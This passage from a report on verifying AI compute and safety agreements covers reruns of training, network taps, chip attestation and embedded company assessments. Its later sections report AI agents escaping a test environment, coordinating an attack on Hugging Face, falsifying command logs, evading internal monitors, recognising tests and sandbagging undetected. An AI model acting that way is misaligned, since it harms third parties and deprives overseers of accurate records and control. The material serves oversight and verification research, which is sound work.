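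Some researchers expect power readings to be more useful when combined with other sensors. A circuit gives off weak radio waves at the frequency of its clock, so an antenna beside the rack might measure the clock speed without relying on the chip to report it. Inspectors could then look up the corresponding voltage in the manufacturer's data. Other researchers have already measured magnetic signals from the power circuits of graphics chips. Nobody has yet shown that an antenna could measure clock speed in a full data centre, with thousands of chips running and an owner who does not want it to work.

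## Checking that declared training and use took place as stated

A power meter limits hidden work only if inspectors can confirm by other means that the declared work happened. The most direct way is to repeat the work, but repeating a whole training run would take about as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat a random sample. The company first commits to a detailed record, and a computer that both sides accept then reruns the pieces the inspectors choose. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to older checks on outsourced computing, such as volunteer projects that mixed in tasks with known answers.

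### Recording a training run

At each step of training, the software takes a batch of data, works out how the weights should change, and changes them. It periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights together with the running averages that help set the size of the next change. The work between two checkpoints is a segment. Anyone who has the first checkpoint, the code, the data in the right order and the seeds for the software's random choices can rerun that segment.

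Before training starts, the company gives inspectors hashes of the code, the data and the initial weights. During training it also hashes each checkpoint. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' deep-learning experiments, arranges these hashes in a Merkle tree. The software hashes them together in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single hash (the root) is left. The company has to publish only the root. A tree of 100,000 checkpoints has 17 levels, so the company can later prove that a checkpoint is in the tree by handing over the checkpoint and 17 other hashes, about half a kilobyte of data. A substitute checkpoint would lead to a different root.

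Inspectors choose the segments only after they have the root. If the company knew the choice in advance, it could do those segments honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* suggests taking the random numbers from the next block of a blockchain, which nobody can know when the company commits. Two governments could instead use a coin-flip protocol. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses one to generate random numbers for network equipment. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other its hash. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as one side chose randomly. The treaty would have to treat a refusal to reveal as a violation, or a government could back out whenever it disliked the result.

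Storing the record takes a lot of space. A model with 10¹² weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100,000 checkpoints would fill 200 petabytes even without the running averages. *SciCheck* reduces this by drawing segments at the end of each epoch (one pass through the data) and letting the scientist delete the rest. Frontier developers often go through most of their data only about once, so a treaty would need segments to be drawn more often. Deletion also prevents inspectors from examining the records again later. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design by Naci Cankaya of MIRI for verification between rival states, relies on keeping old records so that inspectors can re-examine them with better software, which means a cheat would also have to fool tests that don't exist yet.

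### Running a segment again

In *SciCheck*, the verifier checks the segment's files against the root, restores the first checkpoint, repeats the steps with the recorded batches, and compares the final weights with the ones on record:

error = gap between the rerun's final weights and the recorded ones ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

The error has to be divided by the distance the rerun moved the weights, because a segment changes them only slightly. Suppose running a segment would have changed the weights by 0.1 per cent, but the company skipped it and recorded the starting weights as the result. The recorded weights would be within 0.1 per cent of the correct ones, which looks like a good match. The error is 100 per cent when measured as a share of the distance the rerun moved the weights.

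A frontier model is too big for most secure hardware to load at once. Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, therefore divides the work by layers as well as by steps. A model is a stack of layers, each passing its results to the next. AFTUNE records the values that cross the edges of a block, such as four layers over three steps, and a secure enclave (a protected area inside a processor) can replay that block without loading the rest of the model. If every block is correct and starts from exactly the values its neighbours ended with, the whole run is correct. In tests with several open-source models, AFTUNE slowed training only a little. But Jin and colleagues designed it for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model, and they leave out of scope attacks on the enclave, which would be a treaty inspector's biggest worry.

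Inspectors can check a model's use in much the same way, by sending recorded requests through the declared model again. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the company also has to record the random seed. Two similar models might still give the same answer to a short request. Inspectors could therefore ask for some of the values the model calculated while producing the answer, which are much harder to match with a different model.

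### Why honest reruns differ, and how to set a tolerance

Computers round the numbers they calculate with, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of products in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the number of requests in a batch, how the work is divided between chips, and sometimes which part of a chip finishes first. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that a different driver or operating system can also change the numbers.

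Even a tiny difference in the weights changes the hash, so a mismatch between a rerun's hash and the record proves nothing by itself. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* suggests using exact hashes for stages that always give the same result, such as preparing the data. For the training step alone, inspectors would compare the numbers themselves and accept any error below a tolerance.

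To set the tolerance, engineers can rerun honest segments many times on the hardware that both sides will use and measure how much the results vary. A tolerance that is too tight produces false alarms, while one that is too loose lets someone cheat without exceeding it. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training bought from an outside provider, has to assume that whoever sets the tolerance does so honestly and fixes it before the provider starts work. Under a treaty, the parties would negotiate the tolerance, and a company that wanted a loose one could submit software for the calibration runs that makes results vary more than necessary.

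Multiple reruns can reduce false alarms. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) recommends running each multi-stage AI workflow several times and judging the median error. Suppose an honest rerun exceeds the tolerance 5 per cent of the time. Inspectors would get about 114 false alarms from 2,280 single reruns. The median of five reruns exceeds the tolerance only if at least three of them do, which happens about 0.12 per cent of the time if they vary independently. Inspectors would then get two or three false alarms, but the reruns would take five times as much computation. Using the median doesn't help if the company's original run was the unusual one, because all five reruns would disagree with it.

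A company could also cheat by nudging the weights in a chosen direction in every segment while staying below the tolerance each time. Ordinary rounding errors point in more or less random directions and largely cancel out, but these deliberate changes would add up, so inspectors should check whether the small errors in different segments point the same way.

The better solution is to remove the variation. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that many fast systems for running models already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. They add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that gives the same results at any batch size, apparently with little loss of speed. A company might only have to log a few more details about each job. Large training runs are harder to reproduce exactly, but Baker and colleagues found some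 experiments in which the random variation in training was small compared with the signs of cheating, which suggests that a tolerance could work for training.

### How many segments to rerun

The IAEA's sampling rule for nuclear stores also gives the number of segments to rerun. The table assumes a run of 100,000 segments and a required detection probability of 90 per cent. The last column shows the number of H100-class chips needed to finish the reruns in a month if the original run took 10²⁶ operations.

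| False segments | Segments to rerun | Share of the run | Chips needed for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 | 0.23% | 220 |
| 100 | About 2,280 | 2.3% | 2,200 |
| 10 | About 20,600 | 20.6% | 20,000 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 90% | 87,000 |

These figures assume that the company cannot change its record or predict which segments will be chosen, that every false segment fails its rerun, and that the 100,000 segments include all the training. If a loose tolerance lets false segments pass half the time, inspectors need roughly twice as many reruns to catch 100 of them.

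Whether 2.3 per cent is enough depends on what a company could do with 100 false segments, which is a thousandth of its training. A fraction this small can matter, since in the earlier distillation example, training a small model on a large one's answers added only a thousandth to its total. Hiding a thousandth of a run is hard when 2,200 chips spend a month checking, but hiding a ten-thousandth is much easier.

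Smaller segments can reduce the computing needed for the check. If the company saved checkpoints ten times as often, there would be a million segments, of which 1,000 would be false. Inspectors would need 2,300 checks, as in the earlier example of a million computing jobs, but each rerun would be a tenth as long, so they would repeat only 0.23 per cent of the run. The company would have to hash ten times as many checkpoints and store more of them. Smaller segments would not reduce the computing needed if each of the original false segments contained only one false short segment, because there would still be 100 false segments among the million.

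As with testing chips for tampering, about 3,000 random checks on a model in use are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of requests were falsely declared, however many requests there are. Cankaya's draft describes a hypothetical fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day, of which 0.1 per cent is 17 million. The checks would be enough to detect a company that routinely serves an unapproved model, but they would probably miss a small team that uses an approved model for forbidden research.

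### Forged records that pass a rerun

A successful rerun shows that the declared code and data give the declared result, but not that the company ran them at the stated time. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to confirm that a declaration is both faithful, meaning that the program gives the declared result, and unique, meaning that nobody could in practice have produced the declaration without doing the work.

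In the simplest forgery, a company presents the first half of one real training run and the second half of another as a single run. Only the segment at the join would fail if rerun, so inspectors would have to rerun 90 per cent of the segments to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it, as the last row of the table shows. Because the weights would jump suddenly at the join, it works much better to have a program check every segment for such jumps. This takes little computation, since no training has to be repeated.

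The company could also forge a training history by working backwards from a finished model. It could choose the initial weights, the data or the data order so that a false history seems to lead to that model, or submit "training" code that copies the final weights from a file labelled as data. Inspectors can require random initial weights and a random data order, read the code, and test each checkpoint for memorization of the data it was supposedly just trained on. Compute accounting also limits the chip time available for forgery.

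These defences are useful but rest on rules of thumb. According to Baker and colleagues, they have had only limited testing, and a new attack may get past them all. They also suit reinforcement learning poorly, because much of the data comes from the model's own attempts, which can't be shuffled beforehand. Inspectors would have to check separately that the company had not designed the data to support a forgery.

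A company might also exaggerate how much computing its declared work took, to account for chip time spent on something else. For example, it could declare the same job twice, or add calculations to the code that don't affect the result and never run them. Inspectors can search for duplicates fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect the useless calculations to be harder to detect.

### Attestation, network taps and proof of training

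A proof-of-training protocol, such as *SciCheck*, is a fixed set of rules for this procedure of commitments and reruns. Taps on the network cables and attestation built into the chips also provide evidence of what a company ran.

With attestation, a chip could sign a certificate that names the code, data and starting weights behind a result. A limited version already exists as open-source software. The chip could also keep a count that only goes up, so that inspectors would notice if the company deleted a certificate. The hardest part is identifying the model, because a company could declare one set of weights while disguising another as ordinary output, and the software that issues the certificates would have to detect this.

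*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that many modern processors and some AI chips already support confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed, even from the machine's owner. It also reports that Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that would sign a model's outputs, so that anyone could trace them to a specific set of weights. An auditor could use these signatures to confirm that customers get the model that outsiders tested. Developers have their own reason to want the signatures, which would also reveal tampering by an employee.

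Baker and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the security features in the current and next generation of AI chips are robust enough for a treaty. Intel reported that in 2024 people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of confidential computing and related features. Researchers have also published physical attacks on confidential computing that work for someone with access to the machine, which the inspected party would have. Engineers can't repair a flaw in the silicon itself, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

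Network taps avoid relying on the AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues published a design in June 2026 for a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It works as follows:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as the port number, with values from the coin-flip protocol.
2. It holds packets briefly and sends them on at fixed intervals, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
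3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The company stores the contents.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The company has to enter the matching data into a secure facility and show that its declared work explains them.

Each side checks the equipment it distrusts. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light between two fibres, gives the company a copy of everything that goes to the verifier. The company can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that no secrets are leaving with them. The verifier uses other splitters to check the company's equipment, so the two sides don't need a processor that they both trust.

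The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, not to stop the work itself, and some results could still get out. Reruns of a language model must allow for small numerical differences, which gives the company some freedom to encode a message in its choice of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this amounts to about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a fleet of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could send out 40 million hidden bits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making outputs exactly reproducible would close most of this channel. The company could also send information by staging hardware failures and choosing when each answer breaks off, but only about a thousand bits a day.

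Even a perfect gateway would work only if data had no other way out of the building. A radio transmitter, a signal on the power line or an employee with a disk could bypass it. Some forbidden work also produces very little output. The answer to "does this design work?" is one bit, and Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile.

Network taps inside the data centre could observe the work more directly. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap between racks of servers captures whatever passes between them but misses anything that stays within one rack. A tap between individual chips would miss much less, but it would have to handle about a terabyte per second, and engineers would have to modify some of the most advanced and closely guarded parts of the machine. Taps are therefore more practical for models in use,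 which can run on a few hundred chips at a time, than for training, in which many thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

The table compares the three sources of evidence. Its entries on the readiness of chip-based methods and proof of training draw on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), in which Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms.

| | What it can show | What inspectors must trust | Tested scale | Readiness |
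|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attestation in chips** | Which software and model a known chip was running | The chip's design, its manufacture and its secret key | Already in commercial chips, but without proof that it withstands a hostile state | Basic versions available; tamper-resistant metering of a chip's operations needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| **Network gateway** | That declared work explains the sampled traffic | Their own hashing equipment, the splitters, and guards who keep other exits closed | A software simulation at 39 million bits per second, about 2,600 times slower than a single typical cable | Design only; Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months |
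| **Proof of training** | That declared code and data lead to the declared weights | The hashes, the random choice, the tolerance and the computer that does the reruns | Open-source models, in Jin and colleagues' tests | Among the least mature mechanisms |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. The gateway might be faster to install because it uses existing parts and requires no changes to the AI chips. However, that estimate comes from its designers, who have not built one.

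The methods are stronger in combination. A tap limits which records a company can submit, because the record must also match data that crossed the cable at a known time. Reruns can then test whether the recorded work produced that data, and the power meter's readings put an upper limit on how much work the company could have done without sending anything out.

### When neither side trusts the other's chips

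*OVIG* settles disputes with a committee, and assumes that most of its members are honest and that everyone is trying to maximise a financial payoff. These assumptions may suit a commercial market, but the United States and China have no neutral majority to appeal to, and a government might accept losing a deposit to gain a military advantage. The hardware may not be neutral either. If the company's country made the chips that do the reruns, somebody could have designed them to confirm false records.

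Suspicion of this kind already affects trade. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, so the tracking rules in the new defence bill are unlikely to make Chinese officials more willing to trust a certificate signed by an Nvidia chip. American inspectors would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip.

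One response is to test a sample of chips destructively, as AAL-4 calls for. Technicians remove a chip's layers one by one, photograph each with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the declared design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest working on many copies at once, each stripped down to a different layer, and examining only the parts that matter for security. The manufacturer has to disclose the design of at least those parts, and someone then has to search that design for flaws. Open designs for small security components already exist, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the component controls the chip and isn't a decoy.

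Baker and colleagues think these problems may be solvable, while Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build complex chips that rivals can both trust. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. They didn't add or move any circuits, so a comparison of layouts would probably miss the change. Cankaya also says nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This record makes Cankaya's position more convincing for AI chips, which are among the most complex manufactured objects. Inspecting samples may still be worthwhile for small, simple devices.

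In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that each side use its own equipment and compare results. Fast AI chips that nobody fully trusts rerun the declared work, under the control of a much simpler device that one side built for itself. The simple device gives the fast chip the inputs but withholds the result that the company declared, so a sabotaged chip can't just repeat it. The device then compares the chip's result with the declared one.

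Cankaya argues that the chip can then pass only by calculating correctly. This seems too strong, because the company supplies the inputs and could hide the expected answer in them, much like the forger who stores the final weights in a data file. If the company's country also made the chip, the chip could be designed to find the hidden answer. Inspectors could reduce this danger by repeating some of the work on chips from their own country, as Baker and colleagues suggest, although different chips give slightly different numbers, so the comparison would need a looser tolerance.

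A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for trusted hardware. This is a mathematical proof that a calculation gave a certain result, which anyone can check without learning the secret inputs. Producing one is slow, taking about 800 seconds on one chip for a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates in a draft that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. A model a hundred times larger might need ten times as many chips, which is 0.5 per cent of a fleet of 200,000. These figures cover only the use of a model. Jin and colleagues found that the computation required still limits proofs of training to a method that adjusts only a small part of the model.

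### The 2026 pilots

Two companies have begun to test parts of this on real machines. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes its pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's outputs despite small numerical differences. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on memory wipes, which fill a machine's memory with random data so that no undeclared model can remain there.

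*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing, describes a planned test on two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute that uses the servers for its own work. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what they are used for, and which model they have loaded. Security features in the processors would identify the model, while other equipment would sign the power readings and monitor the network. A separate device would compare all this information with a signed list of declared jobs.

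The institute sets its own test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. The institute's team will attack the system by trying to fake attestations and power readings, send data out through hidden channels, and tamper with the machines. Both sides agree on publication rules before testing starts, and failures will be published too. This is much better than a company testing its own product.

Lucid hopes to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. At a site with 100,000 H100-class chips, an error of that size could hide a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year. Lucid says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It considers the hardest parts to be the number of devices and proving that technicians have installed them all correctly.

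Neither pilot appears to have published results by early December 2026, though Amodo has released a first test of memory wiping. Amodo's survey of the field, as Lucid reports it, found good progress on the algorithms for reruns, but rated the security of the rerun servers, the installation of taps and physical security as not on track. It also found that nobody had started testing a complete rerun system by attacking it. Lucid has given itself 18 months to do so. If that period began in mid-2026, it will run until about the end of 2027, when Brundage and colleagues hoped the first AAL-4 audits might be possible.

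## Examining models, staff and decisions from inside the company

Hardware evidence can show which programs a company's chips ran, but not whether the results were dangerous. Even if the attestations, reruns and power readings all showed that a data centre ran one declared model throughout October, inspectors would not know whether that model could help somebody make a nerve agent, or whether its filters would stop a determined user. They also would not know whether the manager who approved its release had read the test results. To find out, somebody has to test the model, read the company's records and talk to its staff.

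In 2026 several companies began letting outsiders do some of this inside company offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. The lead authors work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The paper argues that some risks are very hard to assess from outside, because a company's internal systems change constantly and a copy made for remote testers may not match the original.

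### The examination, step by step

Inspectors should start with a list of every model the company has. For each one, the company would give the hash of its weights, the earlier model it came from, the people and programs that can use it, and the tools it can reach. A training run can leave thousands of checkpoints, so the list needs a cut-off. One sensible rule would be to include only checkpoints that somebody has run outside their own training. Inspectors can then compare the list with storage records and access logs, and ask about any unlisted terabyte-sized file that staff keep loading.

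The list has to include models that only staff use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise inside the company, often long before release. For example, a model with harmful goals might copy itself without authorisation or tamper with the training of its successor. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before its release.

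The next step is to test the models without their safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them, so a tester can't learn from a refusal whether the model could have answered. Inspectors therefore need a version that doesn't refuse, with the filters off and the tools and time a serious attacker would have. They can then switch the safeguards back on and try to get past them. If the model has a dangerous ability but its safeguards hold, the company's security against theft becomes much more important.

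Inspectors with access to the weights can also train the model further to look for hidden abilities. A company could have taught the model to hide an ability unless the request contains a password. Researchers have built models like this as a test, and found that further training on a few good answers often revealed the hidden ability.

Training data can help explain why a model behaves as it does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wants investigators to be able to search training data automatically for earlier cases of the same misbehaviour, according to The Decoder. For a more thorough investigation, they could retrain the model without part of the data and see what changes. In reinforcement learning, the data includes practice tasks and the programs that grade them. Charnock and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of these tasks to see whether a model can earn a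 high score by cheating. A sample reveals much less commercially valuable information than the full set would.

Inspectors then have to confirm that customers and staff use the model that passed the tests. They can do most of this checking with hashes and attestation, provided these cover the filters, tools and instructions as well as the weights. They could also open ordinary customer accounts under other names and repeat some of the tests through them.

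Records of decisions are harder to check, partly because there are so many. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. A better approach is to pick a few real decisions at random and follow each from start to finish. For a release, inspectors would look for the test results, any objections, the approval and the launch, and put them in chronological order. For an alarm about an AI system's behaviour, they would find out who looked at it, how soon, and whether an automatic filter discarded similar alarms before anyone saw them.

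By this point inspectors have specific questions for staff, such as why a manager approved a model two days before the results came in. They can ask several people the same question separately and compare the answers with the records.

Unannounced visits test whether what inspectors saw on planned visits was normal. Suppose a forbidden job takes 30 days. A visit on the first of every month would nearly always fall during the job, but the company could pause it for the day. If inspectors instead drew lots each morning, with a one-in-thirty chance of a visit, the company could not prepare for them. They would still come about once a month on average, and would have a 64 per cent chance of arriving at least once during the job.

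Charnock and colleagues warn that such visits are difficult and costly to organise, since a company may need time to vet the visitors, prepare secure laptops and arrange supervision. Inspectors who already work in the building would avoid most of these delays. But inspectors based at headquarters would still need transport and entry rights to inspect a distant data centre without warning.

### The embedded assessments of 2026

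METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, which are models that use tools to do tasks on their own. The assessment was a one-off, and METR's public account describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix a problem. In the same period, METR assessed risks from internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, partly through a detailed questionnaire. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says this process involved more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations.

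The second assessment followed an emergency in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, worked at OpenAI for six days to find out why the agents did this.

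The investigators had planned to stay for two days. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evidence included about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries, far more than three people could read. The team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 of computing. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. This seriously limited their investigation of why the model acted as it did, because they could not recreate the situation and see whether it would do the same thing again.

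METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that one person from each organisation spent three weeks on the test, from 21 July to 11 August. They had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documents and the instructions given to the monitoring software, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page report to OpenAI covered the monitoring system as it stood when they arrived and left out changes that OpenAI was already making.

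The tests at Anthropic and OpenAI both uncovered previously unknown weaknesses that could let agents avoid monitoring. This is good evidence that outsiders with enough access can find weaknesses in a few weeks that a company's own staff have missed. It is much weaker evidence that outsiders could find weaknesses that staff were hiding, because both companies had agreed to the tests and their engineers helped explain the systems.

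In September, company leaders promised to go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would host outside reviewers permanently and give them desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee level" access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. More than 100 people then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks companies to host several organisations, let them describe their access openly, and encourage them to report where their conclusions differ.

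Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI has started more cautiously. In November it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when staff use the models, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it.

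Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The team can study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, but may not publish results about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

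Transluce acknowledges that this is not comparable to employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) makes the same comparison with Altman's promise. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. For now, a foreign government reading Transluce's public report would learn nothing about the internal models, which it has no other way to examine.

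### GovAI's recommendations compared with AAL-4

Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies begin embedded assessments now and make them continuous. At a minimum, evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, how it limits what those agents can do, and whether models behave as their developers intend throughout training and use. The company would give a specific reason whenever it refused a request for information. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow rules for removing secrets. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board.

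The table compares these recommendations with the 2026 assessments and with AAL-4.

| | 2026 assessments | GovAI's recommendations | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | One or a few topics each | Three areas of internal AI use, then wider | The whole company, including its hardware and management |
| **Length** | From six days to four months; ongoing at Anthropic | Continuous | Continuous |
| **Access** | Limited by agreement; "employee-like" for METR at Anthropic | Equal to that of comparable staff | Full access for every audit team |
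| **Evidence** | The company's own systems, records and staff | The same | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, attestation and tests of the chips |
| **Surprise visits** | None announced | An option, but not among the main recommendations | Short notice, and regularly none |
| **Several teams** | Yes, mostly on different topics | Where the work requires more expertise | Yes, checking the same things independently |
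| **Whistleblowers** | Company policies and existing law | Protect existing rights, including those of evaluators | Bounties for reports of theft or hidden compute |
| **Unresolved problems** | Executives and a board committee, in Transluce's pilot | The board now; a government body later | Government involvement expected |

GovAI's recommendations match AAL-4 most closely on length and differ from it most on evidence. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access can be deceived in the same ways as an employee. If the company's leaders have hidden a project from most of their staff, that access won't reveal it, but compute accounts and tamper-evident logs might.

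Charnock and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the AAL proposal with Brundage and colleagues, call their recommendations a starting point. They did not set out to write a treaty, but they suggest that embedded evaluators could later check whether companies keep to agreed limits on computing, deployment or the use of AI to speed up AI research. To do this, evaluators would mainly need to be able to compare what they see in the offices with the hardware evidence. For example, an evaluator who learns that a team expects results from a large experiment on Friday can check whether the compute accounts include it.

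Staffing an audit may be as hard as getting access. Chiodo argues that an audit team can't audit a role in the development team unless it has someone to match that role. By this standard, the largest 2026 team, with six people, could examine only a small part of a frontier company. Auditors who stay at a company for years may also lose their independence by becoming too friendly with its staff to criticise them.

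### Models that behave differently in tests

All these assessments rely to some extent on tests of models, and a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Transluce found in August 2026 that frontier models behaved slightly differently, on average, depending on who they thought was asking. When the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory, their answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but that newer ones no longer visibly do so.

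A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the rate at which a model misbehaves in real use, and *r* the share of tests that it recognises. Assume that it always behaves well in a test it recognises and otherwise acts as it would in real use. The rate of misbehaviour that testers can expect to see is then

observed rate = *p*(1 − *r*)

If 3,000 tests show no misbehaviour, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves in less than about 0.1 per cent of tests. Dividing that figure by 1 − *r*, the share of tests the model does not recognise, gives the limit on *p*, its rate of misbehaviour in real cases. If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, it could still misbehave in up to 1 per cent of real cases. If it recognises 99 per cent, the limit is 10 per cent. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit, however many tests are run.

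Nobody knows how to measure *r* properly. Testers can count how often a model's reasoning mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Charnock and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested in 2 per cent of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20 per cent later. These figures are best read as minimums for how often o3 recognised a test.

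Replaying an incident does not remove this difficulty. Suppose a model attacked a real software project during a test. Inspectors rerun the scenario but tell the model that the project belongs to a real, unrelated person, and the model attacks just as often.

That result would make it hard to argue that the model attacked simply because it thought nobody would be hurt. But the model might not have believed what the inspectors told it. If a newer model attacked less often in the same replay and mentioned more often that it was in a test, the replay alone couldn't show whether it had become safer or better at noticing tests. Inspectors should also be wary of treating a model's answers about what it would do as evidence, because it may recognise the question as a test too.

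A model can also pass a test because the test covers the wrong situations. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's automated tests detected no severe misalignment in an experimental model called Hacker-Opus. Yet the model readily took part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Testers built that simulation after a real attack had shown them what to look for, and they would not have had this help with a new kind of failure.

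A model may also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that its model Astra could do this when told to, without being detected even by monitors designed to catch it. A cheating company could therefore add a hidden instruction to fail the parts of a test that measure dangerous abilities. Inspectors can guard against this by running the weights themselves with their own instructions, then training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. This training may not work if a capable model resists it, so a low score would not prove that the model lacks the ability.

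Chiodo proposes sampling what models do when they don't detect that they are being watched. Steinhardt objects that samples of past use can't reveal a new problem before it happens. For a treaty, samples of real use can show whether a company has broken a rule, and the sampling mathematics applies to them without the factor of 1 − *r*, provided the models can't predict which records inspectors will choose. Only tests can show what a model might do in circumstances it hasn't yet encountered, but tests are also the method whose results suffer most when models recognise that they are being inspected.

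### False records that the company believes

A company can also mislead inspectors without knowing it, because AI systems now write much of its code and many of its records. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran. METR and Redwood found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, and estimated that about a tenth of the agents' activity was also missing because machines had restarted or jobs had ended early. An OpenAI manager could have given an inspector these transcripts as a full account without knowing that they were incomplete and that some contained false records.

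Ordinary mistakes can also make a company's declarations false. Developers usually avoid rewarding a model for what it writes in its private reasoning, since this could teach it to hide its intentions. Anthropic discovered that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on this reasoning in 8 per cent of the training episodes it examined. If the company had signed a treaty declaration that it never trained models this way, the declaration would have been false without anyone having lied.

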